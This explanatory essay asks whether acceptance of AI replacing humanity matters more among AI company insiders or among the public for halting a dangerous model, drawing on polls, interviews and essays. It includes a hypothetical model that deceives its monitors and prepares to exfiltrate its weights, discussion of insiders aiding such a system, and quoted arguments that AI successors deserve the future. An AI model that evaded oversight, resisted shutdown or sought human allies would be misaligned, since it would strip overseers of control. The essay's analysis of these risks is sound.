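# Whose acceptance of AI replacing humans matters more, the public's or AI company insiders'?

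## The argument, its rival and the terms needed to compare them

AI successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence. The view has gained ground among technologists over the past decade, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), and some who hold it work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. If one of these systems became dangerous, someone would have to stop it, and successionists might not want to.

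One view is that acceptance of AI replacing humans is more worrying among the few people who build and guard advanced AI, because they could help a dangerous system directly. The other is that the public's acceptance matters more, because public opinion shapes the laws and elections that a shutdown may depend on, while rules requiring several people's approval limit what any one employee can do.

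An invented case shows the difference. A company discovers that one of its models has been hiding its work from the staff who monitor it and preparing to copy itself to outside servers. The model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The government orders a halt, which requires the company to stop the model's training, use and spread, at least for a time. An engineer with the password to the servers thinks the model deserves to inherit the planet more than humans do, and she would rather it kept running. Some of the model's users and some voters would also rather it kept running. Suppose this sympathy spread a little further, either among the engineers or among the voters. Which change would do more to keep the model running?

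### From welcome to resignation

People accept replacement to very different degrees. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Richard Sutton, a prominent researcher in reinforcement learning (training programs by reward), holds that succession to AI is "inevitable" and that "we should not resist" it. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, gives a reason to want it. At a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, which a Vox reporter attended, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He argued that if AI could carry the flame much further, people should let it.

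Others do not mind. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who writes about the culture of San Francisco's AI industry, described an influential figure in AI who cared far more about what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than about what would happen to humans next year. Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed her in June 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Sun calls such views "successionist-lite", and Qureshi sums them up as indifference to a future run by AIs, or even a preference for it.

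Some people are resigned. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big companies and expects an AI to rule over humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he could see no other. He most feared that everyone might die. "Successionist sentiment" covers everything from active support to indifference and resignation, a range wide enough to cause problems later on. Sutton's position is a reason to resist a halt, while the resigned builder would presumably welcome one if he believed that anybody could still bring it about.

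The boundaries of the definition are also disputed. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the word hides a larger group of people who want to merge with machines or upload their minds, and who reject the idea of separate AIs pushing humans aside. Those people fall outside the definition, because someone can hope to become partly a machine without being content to see another machine take over. Teslo sets apart "handoverism", the view that humanity should survive but entrust its direction to an AI. Handoverism falls inside the definition, which depends on who is dominant, whether or not humans survive. However, the version Teslo discusses, from the blogger Scott Alexander, requires people to satisfy themselves first that the AI is fully aligned, so someone who takes that condition seriously has no reason to protect a misaligned system.

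### The insider argument

An insider is a person whose job gives access to a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time), to its weights, to its training, or to the decision to run or stop it. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds a copy of them can run the model. A company's accountant is therefore not an insider, while a board member with a vote on whether to keep a model running is one. The argument for worrying about insiders goes like this:

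1. Few people can build a frontier model or stop one.
2. Some of these people hold successionist views.
3. Access turns a view into an act. A person who can reach the weights, the monitoring or the off switch can help a misaligned AI, where an outsider could only wish it well.

So a given amount of successionist sentiment does more harm among insiders than among anyone else.

Sun is a source for the premise that few people shape frontier AI. She told 80,000 Hours that because "really very few people" do so, their personal beliefs become "load bearing" for decisions about what gets built and who may buy it. She cited pay packages of $100 million as a sign of how scarce these people are, and gave examples of personal beliefs shaping such decisions. The designers of the early internet believed that networks should be open to one another, and the internet still runs on open protocols. DeepMind,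 now Google's AI laboratory, could find almost no investors until Luke Nosek of the venture firm Founders Fund backed it because he personally believed that machines could reach general intelligence. Anthropic declines to sell to Chinese companies because of its leaders' principles, against its commercial interest.

These are good examples, but the designers, investor and chief executive in them all had the authority to make their decisions. The cases support the premise for people at the top of a company and are much weaker evidence about an engineer who defies her employer. They also concern building and selling rather than stopping. Building a frontier model takes rare skill, but a court, a regulator or a data centre operator might be able to stop one, so the number of people who can stop a model may differ from the number who can build it.

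There is fairly good evidence that some insiders hold successionist views, though it comes mostly from anonymous remarks. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and something of the human spirit would live on in them. In Sun's interview, a man at a conference worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after advanced AI arrived. Public statements are harder to interpret. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who founded xAI, called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main one. Torres notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*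 (2026) that many people took this as approval of replacement.

Sun does not think that most people at the companies share these views. When Qureshi asked whether the talk was just posturing and edgy humour, she granted that some of it was hyperbole but said she had seen similar memes change what people do. Her example was the fear of falling into a "permanent underclass", which had led many young people to look for work at AI companies. That fear is a different belief, and acting on it has an obvious personal benefit, so the example doesn't show that favouring succession leads anyone to act.

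There is at least a theoretical reason to expect acceptance of AI replacing humans to be more common among people close to its development. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes an internal conflict among people who advance AI, since most of them know the arguments that it could be catastrophic and nearly all of them want to think of themselves as good. A story in which replacement is "desirable, heroic, or inevitable" removes the conflict. Kulveit argues that the pressure to adopt such a story grows as artificial general intelligence approaches and as a person's social circle gets closer to its development. The essay proposes this mechanism but does not measure it, and it lists other ways to relieve the same discomfort, such as believing that it is better for the good side to build the technology first.

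The premise that insiders with access will act on their views is the weakest of the three. Neither Sun nor Vox describes an insider who has done anything on an AI's behalf. Sun complains only that it is hard to make progress on safety policy when influential people won't agree that humans should stay in control. An insider could also favor succession in general without wanting to protect the particular system that the government wants to halt. Faggella asks for a *worthy* successor, and a model caught deceiving its makers may not look like one. But Vox describes successionists who think it wrong to align AIs with human values at all, and they would not see misalignment as a reason to reject a system.

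Insiders can also keep a dangerous system going without sympathy for it. Sun found "a pretty broad sense of techno-determinism" in the industry, the belief that somebody will build superintelligence no matter what any one person does. An engineer who thinks this way may dread the result and still keep working. If determinism causes most of the harm, persuading insiders to give up successionism would change little.

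### The counterargument and its two halves

The public is everyone without an insider's access, acting as voters, customers, protesters or users. The argument that the public's acceptance matters more has to be pieced together from the work of writers who were mostly arguing about something else. It consists of two claims that need separate defences.

The political half of the argument is that a lasting halt requires government action, because if one company stops alone, its rivals will continue. Governments can go only as far as voters let them. If the public accepts AI replacing humans, it is therefore harder for governments to impose a halt, because regulation is less likely to pass and candidates are less likely to run on the issue.

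The control half concerns multi-party control, a rule that two or more people must approve a sensitive action such as copying the weights. The rule limits what any single insider can do, and how much it does so depends on the number of approvals required and how independent the approvers are. When sympathisers are scarce, a sympathiser can seldom count on the next approver being one too.

Lectures that Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026 partly support the political half of the argument. Christiano is a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him as saying that an AI working against a government could "recruit human allies" and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. He added that during an attempted shutdown,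 "a person on the street" might not be able to tell whether the fault lay with the AI or with a government or company abusing it. This supports the idea that a halt depends on what ordinary people believe. It gives less support to the idea that *successionism* would be the problem, since a confused citizen can withhold support from a shutdown without having any opinion about humanity's successor.

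Adam Kirsch's essay *The People Cheering for Humanity's End* comes closer to successionism itself. Kirsch finds that some philosophers, novelists and political activists, as well as engineers, wish for an end to human primacy. One source of this wish is disgust at the destruction of nature. He thinks it could transform politics, but he doesn't explain how it would change votes or laws.

Scott Alexander weighs the two audiences most directly, though his subject is how to campaign for safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him, summarises his position in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. On that summary, Alexander thinks mass awareness and educated politicians help a plan for a global pause, while persuading the companies to take alignment seriously helps plans for a world without one. He prefers a pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and he expects a large share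 of the good outcomes to come without one. If he is right, the public's opinion matters most for achieving a pause, but insiders' opinions still matter a great deal because there will probably be no pause.

Sun gives the political half mixed support. She said that ordinary people "actually have no leverage" over AI, and that they protest against data centres because those are the only target they can reach. But in the same interview she expected candidates in the 2028 presidential race to build campaigns around AI, which would give voters some leverage.

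Either half of the counterargument can hold without the other. If no halt can last without a popular law, but a lone engineer can copy the weights to a server abroad, the political half is true and the control half is false. A country could then vote for a halt and still lose control of the model. If every sensitive action needs three signatures, but a handful of executives decide within hours whether to stop a model, the control half is true, but the public has no time to influence the decision. Tight controls take power from the single insider, but they do not by themselves give it to voters. It may pass instead to the executives who write the rules.

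### Acting, blocking and keeping quiet

A sympathiser can affect a halt in three ways, and the two arguments have different ones in mind.

An insider who accepts AI replacing humans can act for the AI by copying its weights, switching off a monitor or giving it a password. The insider argument is mainly about such acts. Outsiders have fewer ways to help, but someone who rents a server for an escaped model, or runs its errands for pay, is an ally of the kind Christiano describes.

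A person can block a halt that others have begun. An executive can refuse the order, a customer can sue, and a voter can punish the politician who gave it. Multi-party control does little to prevent blocking and can make it easier. If a company requires two approvals to shut a model down, either approver can veto the shutdown.

She can also fail to demand a halt. For example, an engineer might see a warning sign and not report it, or a citizen might hear about the danger and do nothing. This takes only resignation, so it is probably the most common of the three roles. The political half of the counterargument mostly rests on it, because a government that hears no demand for a halt has little reason to impose one. Approval rules cannot cover this role, because nobody needs approval to stay silent.

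### Which population is decisive

To say that one group's opinion matters more than another's is to make a claim about marginal effects. Let *P* be the chance that people halt a dangerous system in time, and let *s* be the share of a group that holds successionist sentiment. The group's marginal effect is

*M* = −Δ*P* / Δ*s*,

the number of percentage points by which the chance of a halt falls when one more percent of the group comes to accept replacement. The decisive population is the group with the larger *M*. "In time" means before an AI takeover, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals call the shots and nobody can effectively stop them. How long that leaves depends on the speed of AI progress.

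A group's size alone does not determine its *M*. In an invented country with 200 million voters and 1,000 insiders, one more percent of either group turns successionist. The table shows how much the chance of a halt falls in each case under two arrangements.

| Arrangement | One percent of voters (2 million people) | One percent of insiders (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A halt needs a new law, and parliament is evenly split | 2 points | 0.1 points |
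| Only the company's staff can act before the model escapes | 0.1 points | 3 points |

The voters are decisive under the first arrangement and the insiders under the second, with the same number of people in each group throughout.

The same figures show how easily one can slip from the weight of a person to the weight of a population. Where a law is needed, each insider who changes her mind lowers the chance of a halt by a hundredth of a point and each voter by a millionth. One insider therefore counts for 10,000 voters, in the very case where the voters are decisive. Sun's remark about load-bearing beliefs is a claim about the weight of a person. It can be entirely correct and leave the contest between the two populations open. (A campaigner would also want to know what it costs to move one percent of each group, which is a further question.)

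*M* can also change within a group. When four voters in five want a halt, losing one percent of them may change nothing, while the same loss could defeat a bill with 51 percent support. Among insiders, the first sympathiser may have the largest effect, if one person with the right access is enough. The groups also influence each other. One reader, commenting on Kulveit's essay, observed that the people who build AI live inside political and market structures which the wider population influences, so a change in public feeling can reach the laboratory through laws, customers and new recruits. Influence also runs from insiders to the public. At Faggella's symposium, Vox met people from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. They have no access to any model and so belong to the public, yet one such adviser's opinion may count for more than those of a great many voters.

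## How many people would accept being replaced by AI

Nobody knows what share of the public or of AI company insiders accepts the idea of AI replacing humanity. No published survey with a sound sample seems to have asked either group directly. Pollsters have asked related questions, such as whether people would work for an AI boss, and journalists have reported what insiders say at parties and conferences.

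A survey question asking whether people would accept being replaced by AI would be hard to write well, because the answer may depend on which future they imagine. *Should The Future Be Human?* (Scott Alexander, 2024) describes two futures that humans no longer run. In one, AIs with recognisable hopes and an interest in art and philosophy settle the galaxy and remember humans fondly. In the other, a machine without consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander could accept a future close to the first but would consider one close to the second a catastrophe. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace people by force, though he doubts that such AIs will appear by default. He might therefore answer a yes-or-no question either way. A useful question would have to describe the AI and what happens to the humans, and offer separate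 answers for people who welcome the prospect, people who don't mind it and people who see no way to prevent it.

### What polls of the public can tell

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 15% of American adults would be willing to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 80% would be unwilling. Interviewers dialled random telephone numbers between 19 and 23 March 2026 and spoke to 1,397 adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The method is good, but the question is very different from whether people would accept AI replacing humans. Someone might take orders from scheduling software for the pay and still be horrified by the end of human rule. However, a person who would gladly see AIs run the world would presumably take a work schedule from one, so 15% is a ceiling on the share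 of enthusiasts. The ceiling is rough, because an admirer of some distant superintelligence might not want today's software as a boss. The poll did not measure how many people are resigned to being replaced.

Another question in the same poll comes closer to the successionists' argument that a better mind ought to take over. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both an AI and a human, and 14% wanted only the human. These answers may reflect a sensible wish for a second opinion rather than loyalty to the species. But they suggest that for most Americans, proof that an AI is better at something is not enough reason to remove the human.

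People accept some kinds of AI authority more readily than others, so no single number can measure how willing the public is to let AI decide things. In the same poll, 36% supported the military's use of AI to select targets, more than twice the share who would accept an AI supervisor.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers more drastic outcomes. Its 1,100 participants rated how likely AI was to do various things within ten years and how good or bad each would be. On the good-or-bad scale, "makes political decisions" averaged −50% and "can no longer be controlled by humans" averaged −46%. These averages don't show whether a small minority approved. "Destroys humanity" averaged −43%, slightly less bad than an AI that knows the participant's secrets and much less bad than misuse by criminals, at −66%. People probably don't prefer extinction to an AI knowing their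 secrets. The participants thought the destruction of humanity unlikely and criminal misuse very likely, and how plausible an outcome seemed probably affected how bad they rated it. A mild rating of an extreme outcome may therefore only mean that people didn't take it seriously.

Low concern raises the same difficulty. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Respondents rated their concern about a list of issues, including "AI dominating humans". On that issue, 25.3% were not at all concerned, 28.3% were somewhat concerned, 20.0% very concerned and 21.1% extremely concerned, while 5.3% said they were unfamiliar with the topic.

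Not everyone in the first quarter is a successionist. Some surely think AI will never dominate anyone, and others trust people to keep it under control. Of this group, only those who expect domination and don't mind it hold successionist sentiment, and the survey cannot identify them. The question also misses successionist sentiment at the other end of the scale. The AI builder who told Teslo that he expected permanent AI rule was frightened, so he would probably have ticked "extremely concerned", yet his resignation to it counts as successionist sentiment too. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll with a similar problem. A quarter of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and did not name AI as one of their two most important issues, but a voter can care a great deal about the issue she ranks third.

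A third kind of proxy is the belief that AIs can feel, which matters because successionists often rest their case on it. Faggella's flame, for example, is consciousness, which an AI that felt nothing could not carry. But a person can think an AI is conscious and still want to switch it off. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which draws on American surveys from 2023, found limited sympathy. People tended to agree with basic protections for sentient AIs but reject stronger commitments, such as joining a public demonstration against their mistreatment. The research team and a group of forecasters had predicted the results in advance, and both underestimated the public's moral concern. So experts' guesses about what the public would never accept, including AI successors, deserve some suspicion.

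A Vox reporter's hunch is that most people are "definitely not okay" with replacement and that the average person would probably find the idea repugnant. That fits the Quinnipiac figures, and most people very likely do reject enthusiastic successionism. But nobody has measured how many are indifferent to replacement or resigned to it.

### Counting insiders

There are no polls of insiders, and the best-known evidence comes from Faggella's "Worthy Successor" symposium, an invitation-only event at the New York Academy of Sciences that was bound to attract sympathisers. One guest, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. Faggella seems to have been right about the room, since his own talk got loud applause. But a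 majority at a meeting for successionists doesn't show how common the view is in the companies some of the guests came from. Attendance doesn't prove agreement either, as Carson's presence shows.

The guests who did want a different future disagreed about what it should be. A biologist at the drinks afterwards hoped that people would merge with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution and theirs, though he thought that only a select group would make it through. Others were transhumanists, who want technology to improve the human species and keep some version of it going. Many of these people fall outside the definition of successionism. Vox could name only the keynote speakers, so readers cannot tell how many of the guests from AI companies were successionists in the strict sense, or what jobs they did. The magazine calls successionism "not a fringe view" and says it is becoming highly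 influential, but that claim is about who holds the view and could be true even if very few people do.

Sun has done something closer to a survey. She interviewed researchers at the frontier companies, some of them friends and some strangers, for about an hour each, off the record, about how they expected AI to change the world. One of her standard questions was what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost all of them said they had no idea. But she told Qureshi that she heard the remarks that worried her most outside these interviews, in casual conversation with prominent people in "the AI community", one at a conference workshop and another on a walk. The man on the walk, the one who cared more about the AIs' distant future than about next year's humans, suggested that once AI had taken over all the work, people might spend their days in virtual-reality headsets watching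 entertainment made to their taste.

She doesn't say how many of these people there are or who they are, so they may or may not be insiders in the strict sense of having access to a model. Her judgement that the view isn't common inside the companies, let alone held by a majority, is still the best estimate available, because she has talked to many of their staff and had no obvious reason to play down the danger.

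Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, agrees that the number is small. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that the few people who hold the belief are "positioned in stations of great influence", Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Lanier also said that many AI researchers complain that people are too committed to their own species. The two remarks are consistent if complaining about bias toward humans is much more common than wanting humans gone.

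The named examples add little to these impressions. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, appears in nearly every account. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that he called efforts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Vox, Landymore and Alexander all describe his quarrel with Elon Musk on the subject at Musk's birthday party in 2015. All four are secondhand accounts of one man's views from more than ten years ago. Sutton has stated his views openly and often, but as Landymore points out, he doesn't run a big technology company or design its models.

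Vox also points to effective accelerationism, a movement founded in 2022 that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Its founder has written that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put the movement's abbreviation in his social media profile, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the founder in a post, "you cannot outaccelerate me." But people can easily repeat a slogan about speed without having any opinion about humanity's replacement, and Altman's post reads more like a boast than a view on that question.

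According to one figure in circulation, 5 to 10% of people in AI development would find it acceptable for AI to supplant humans. The figure goes back at least to a reader's comment beneath Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?*. Another reader had argued that it was odd to end a friendship over something as far-fetched as AI doom, as Musk and Page reportedly had. The commenter replied with a rhetorical question that assumed the figure, asking whether he wasn't angry at the 5 to 10% who would accept being supplanted. The commenter gave no source for it and didn't explain who counts as being in AI development or what they had agreed to. The figure might be roughly right, but it is no better as evidence than Lanier's "small", although its precision makes it seem more reliable.

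A reliable figure for insiders would show how many teams are likely to face this security risk. If 1% of insiders accept replacement, a team of 20 people picked at random has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. At 5% the chance is 64%, and at 10% it is 88%. Real teams aren't random, and like-minded people tend to hire one another, so sympathisers may be concentrated in fewer teams. Six hundred honest answers from randomly chosen insiders would be enough to estimate a true share of 5% to within about two percentage points. The hard part would be getting honest answers, because successionists know that their view is taboo.

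### Researchers and the public on the same questions

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked AI researchers and US adults the same questions about subjective experience in AI, but didn't ask about AI replacing humans. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports answers from 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 US adults chosen to represent the nation. The survey defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view, including feeling pleasure and pain. Each person saw a random seven of fourteen statements about what developers and governments should do.

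| Question | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability that some AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Median probability that one will by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median probability that one will by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Median probability that none ever will | 10% | 25% |
| Agree that developers should never choose to build such AIs | 17% | 41% |
| Disagree with a government ban on them | 66% | 41% |
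| Agree that governments should regulate them now | 41% | 66% |
| Agree that such AIs are more dangerous to humanity than others | 46% | 59% |
| Agree that such AIs should have "computing rights" | 35% | 49% |

Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between AI researchers and the public in when they expect AI to have experiences. But the public was more cautious about whether to build, ban or regulate such systems, by 24 or 25 points on each question. If accepting a risky kind of AI is a sign of successionist sentiment, researchers have more of it than the public does.

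The last row shows the opposite pattern, with the public more willing than the researchers to grant AIs computing rights. These include updates and maintenance, self-development, and access to energy, which would make it harder to justify switching an AI off. The difference only just passed a statistical correction for the number of comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Still, it suggests that people who fear AI more won't necessarily treat it more harshly once it exists. Both groups gave little support to political rights such as voting, and much more to holding such AIs accountable for what they do.

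The researchers in this survey are also a poor stand-in for insiders. A university researcher can publish at an AI conference without ever having access to a frontier model's weights, and would count as a member of the public under the definition used here. The answers are now more than two years old. Researchers also have a professional reason to oppose bans on their own field, whatever they think about humanity's future.

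Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that a majority of researchers thought required it. As AIs do more of this work, people who believe it takes subjective experience will have more grounds to conclude that AIs can feel, while researchers will see only more capable programs. Sympathy for AIs could therefore grow faster among the public than among the people who build them.

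### Why acceptance might spread

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts the opposite. Kulveit starts from the idea that the brain constantly tries to reduce both the mismatch between what it expects and what it encounters and the tension between conflicting beliefs. When many people feel the same tension, an idea that relieves it will tend to spread whether or not it is true. Nobody has to design the idea, because people recombine old themes and a few of the combinations catch on.

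Besides the builder's guilt, the tension Kulveit describes comes from sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side, and a lifelong habit of equating new technology with progress. The public can feel all of these. Insiders may be closer to the work, but artificial general intelligence is getting nearer for everyone. Kulveit's theory therefore predicts more acceptance among insiders now and growing acceptance among the public later.

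The ideas that can be combined into a case for replacement are familiar to ordinary people too. Guilt about what humans have done to animals and the environment can make replacement seem fair. The long campaign against racism makes it easy to present a preference for humans as another prejudice. Seeing AIs as humanity's children leads quite directly to opposing a shutdown. Landymore quotes Sutton asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Kulveit adds that chatbots can also spread such ideas, usually in a mild form such as talk of partnership between humans and AIs, though he finds the overall effect unclear.

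Kulveit calls successionism a "less common" way of escaping the discomfort than easier ones, such as deciding that the risk is low, and he does not predict that it will win. This agrees with Sun's and Lanier's impression that a minority holds the view.

Dreksler and colleagues' figures partly fit his claim about closeness. Researchers were less worried than the public and less willing to hold back, as people who needed to feel good about their work would be. But they might also be less worried because they know more, or because they chose the field when they were already optimistic. A proper test of the claim would compare people at different distances from frontier development, such as university researchers and engineers at the leading companies, and follow them over time.

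One reader objected in the comments on the essay that it explains what causes the belief but ignores people's reasons for it. People may have formed their views by thinking about consciousness and value, and if relieving discomfort discredits a belief, it would discredit many others. The fear of AI could be explained away just as easily, since it offers the thrill of knowing a hugely important secret. Another reader complained that talk of memes lets people dismiss their opponents without making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

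Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote an essay that Kulveit quotes as an example of belief in inevitability, illustrates the objection. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he argues that even AIs that don't share human preferences will probably be conscious. He also expects them to share most human social and moral concepts, because they will have learned from human data. He concludes that they deserve life and liberty no less than people do, and he is happy to grant them some control of the future, as he would grant it to human children whose values differ from his. This falls short of full successionism, because he would share control rather than hand over dominance. But he does give an argument, and anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false.

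Kulveit answered that questions about value and the far future are so hard that a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, so people tend to adopt the ones that suit beliefs they already hold. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes. This is a fair reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't show that any particular person's reasons are bad. The essay also doesn't measure how many successionists reasoned their way to their view and how many adopted it because it suited their existing beliefs.

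Why people accept being replaced by AI affects whether they would support a halt. An engineer who has adopted successionism because it lets her feel good about her work needs to believe that the future will turn out well. If she learned that the model had been deceiving her and preparing to escape, she might lose that comfort and stop believing in successionism. The same news would not undermine Barnett's argument, which was about unaligned AIs from the start.

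## Public alarm in the United States in 2026 and what it changed

If the political half of the counterargument is right, a large change in public opinion about AI should lead to a change in policy. Nobody has yet observed acceptance of replacement spreading through a population, but something close to the opposite happened in the United States in the autumn of 2026. Large majorities told pollsters that AI was developing too fast or might destroy humanity, and a national election followed within weeks. By the start of December, Congress had still enacted no binding rules for frontier models, but voters in dozens of towns had restricted the data centres that train and run them.

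### The warning from inside Anthropic

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity in the company had vested. Leaving therefore probably cost him money, which made him harder to dismiss as a publicity seeker. Other current and former employees gave similar warnings. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), the warnings prompted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to publish an essay in favour of slowing down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that the industry should pace itself. Within weeks Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had joined the calls for a pause. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, she argued in her annual address that if the people developing the technology were clear, Europe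 should be too.

Americans were wary of AI long before Coxon resigned. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had found that just under two thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause until the technology was proven safe. Coxon and his colleagues seem to have drawn more attention to the danger, and they gave politicians a respectable source to cite.

Insiders did this by talking to the public, so it is hard to credit the effect to either group alone. If more insiders accepted replacement, fewer would resign in protest, and voters would hear less about what happens inside the companies. Rules that require several people's approval do not address that loss of information.

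### How much restraint people wanted

Just after the warnings made headlines, the London research firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico. The poll ran from 13 to 15 September and had a margin of error of 2.2 points. Asked to choose between two positions, 48% said that AI is already good enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said that development should continue because of the significant benefits. Another 22% didn't know. The result was much closer among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024, with 44% favoring a pause and 40% favoring continued development.

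In the same poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% saw a moderate risk. These groups total 63%, while 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause. Some of these people may hold successionist sentiment, while others may doubt that a pause would work or may have been unsure.

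Other polls that season found more support for milder measures. In Quinnipiac University's second AI poll, published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of them chose "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown good and 13% called it bad. The headline finding of the September survey in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

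The questions differ too much for exact comparison, but support clearly shrinks as the proposed action becomes more drastic. This is a problem for the counterargument, which concerns a halt, the most drastic action. Still, a voter who opposes a pause on all AI development might support the government shutting down one system that had tried to escape.

Alarm also came with a sense of helplessness. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, yet 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). He is plainly not enthusiastic about AI, but resignation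 like his could keep a citizen quiet when a halt needed public support.

### Why China changes the answer

Politico also asked whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce the risk. On this question, the 17-point lead for caution disappeared and Americans split, according to Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). Nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

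Mentioning a rival makes a pause look riskier, since the country might lose an economic or military advantage. It also makes the pause look less useful, because if an American company stops and a Chinese one carries on, the system that destroys humanity may still be built in China. A voter can therefore be terrified of AI and still oppose a pause by one country. Party loyalty probably adds to the effect. Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and a question about falling behind may remind his supporters of his position.

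Yet large majorities favored caution in some polls that mentioned China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News survey. An older poll from America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, suggests the opposite.

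| Survey | What people weighed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries | Split |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter regulation, even if it might cede the lead to China | Majority for stricter regulation |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
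| America's New Majority Project, 2024 | Whether Chinese leadership in AI is a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home | Plurality agree |

The result depends heavily on how the question describes the tradeoff with China. Taking care seems to have almost no downside, while falling behind is explicitly a loss. On this evidence, support for regulation holds up fairly well when a question mentions China, but support for stopping holds up much less well. A government that wanted to order a lasting halt would therefore find it much easier if it could show that China was stopping too.

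### Washington's answer before the election

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the boldest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence: the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. The bill's reach would depend heavily on how many of these criteria a system had to meet, because AI already speeds up some research.

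The issue did not divide people neatly by party. Sanders appeared with Steve Bannon, a far-right former Trump adviser, at a Washington forum called the Pro-Human Assembly, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But Trump rejected the ban, arguing that America should lead the race. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. At the end of the month, Congress could plausibly pass only one of them before the election, a "relatively toothless" measure on the electricity costs of AI, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

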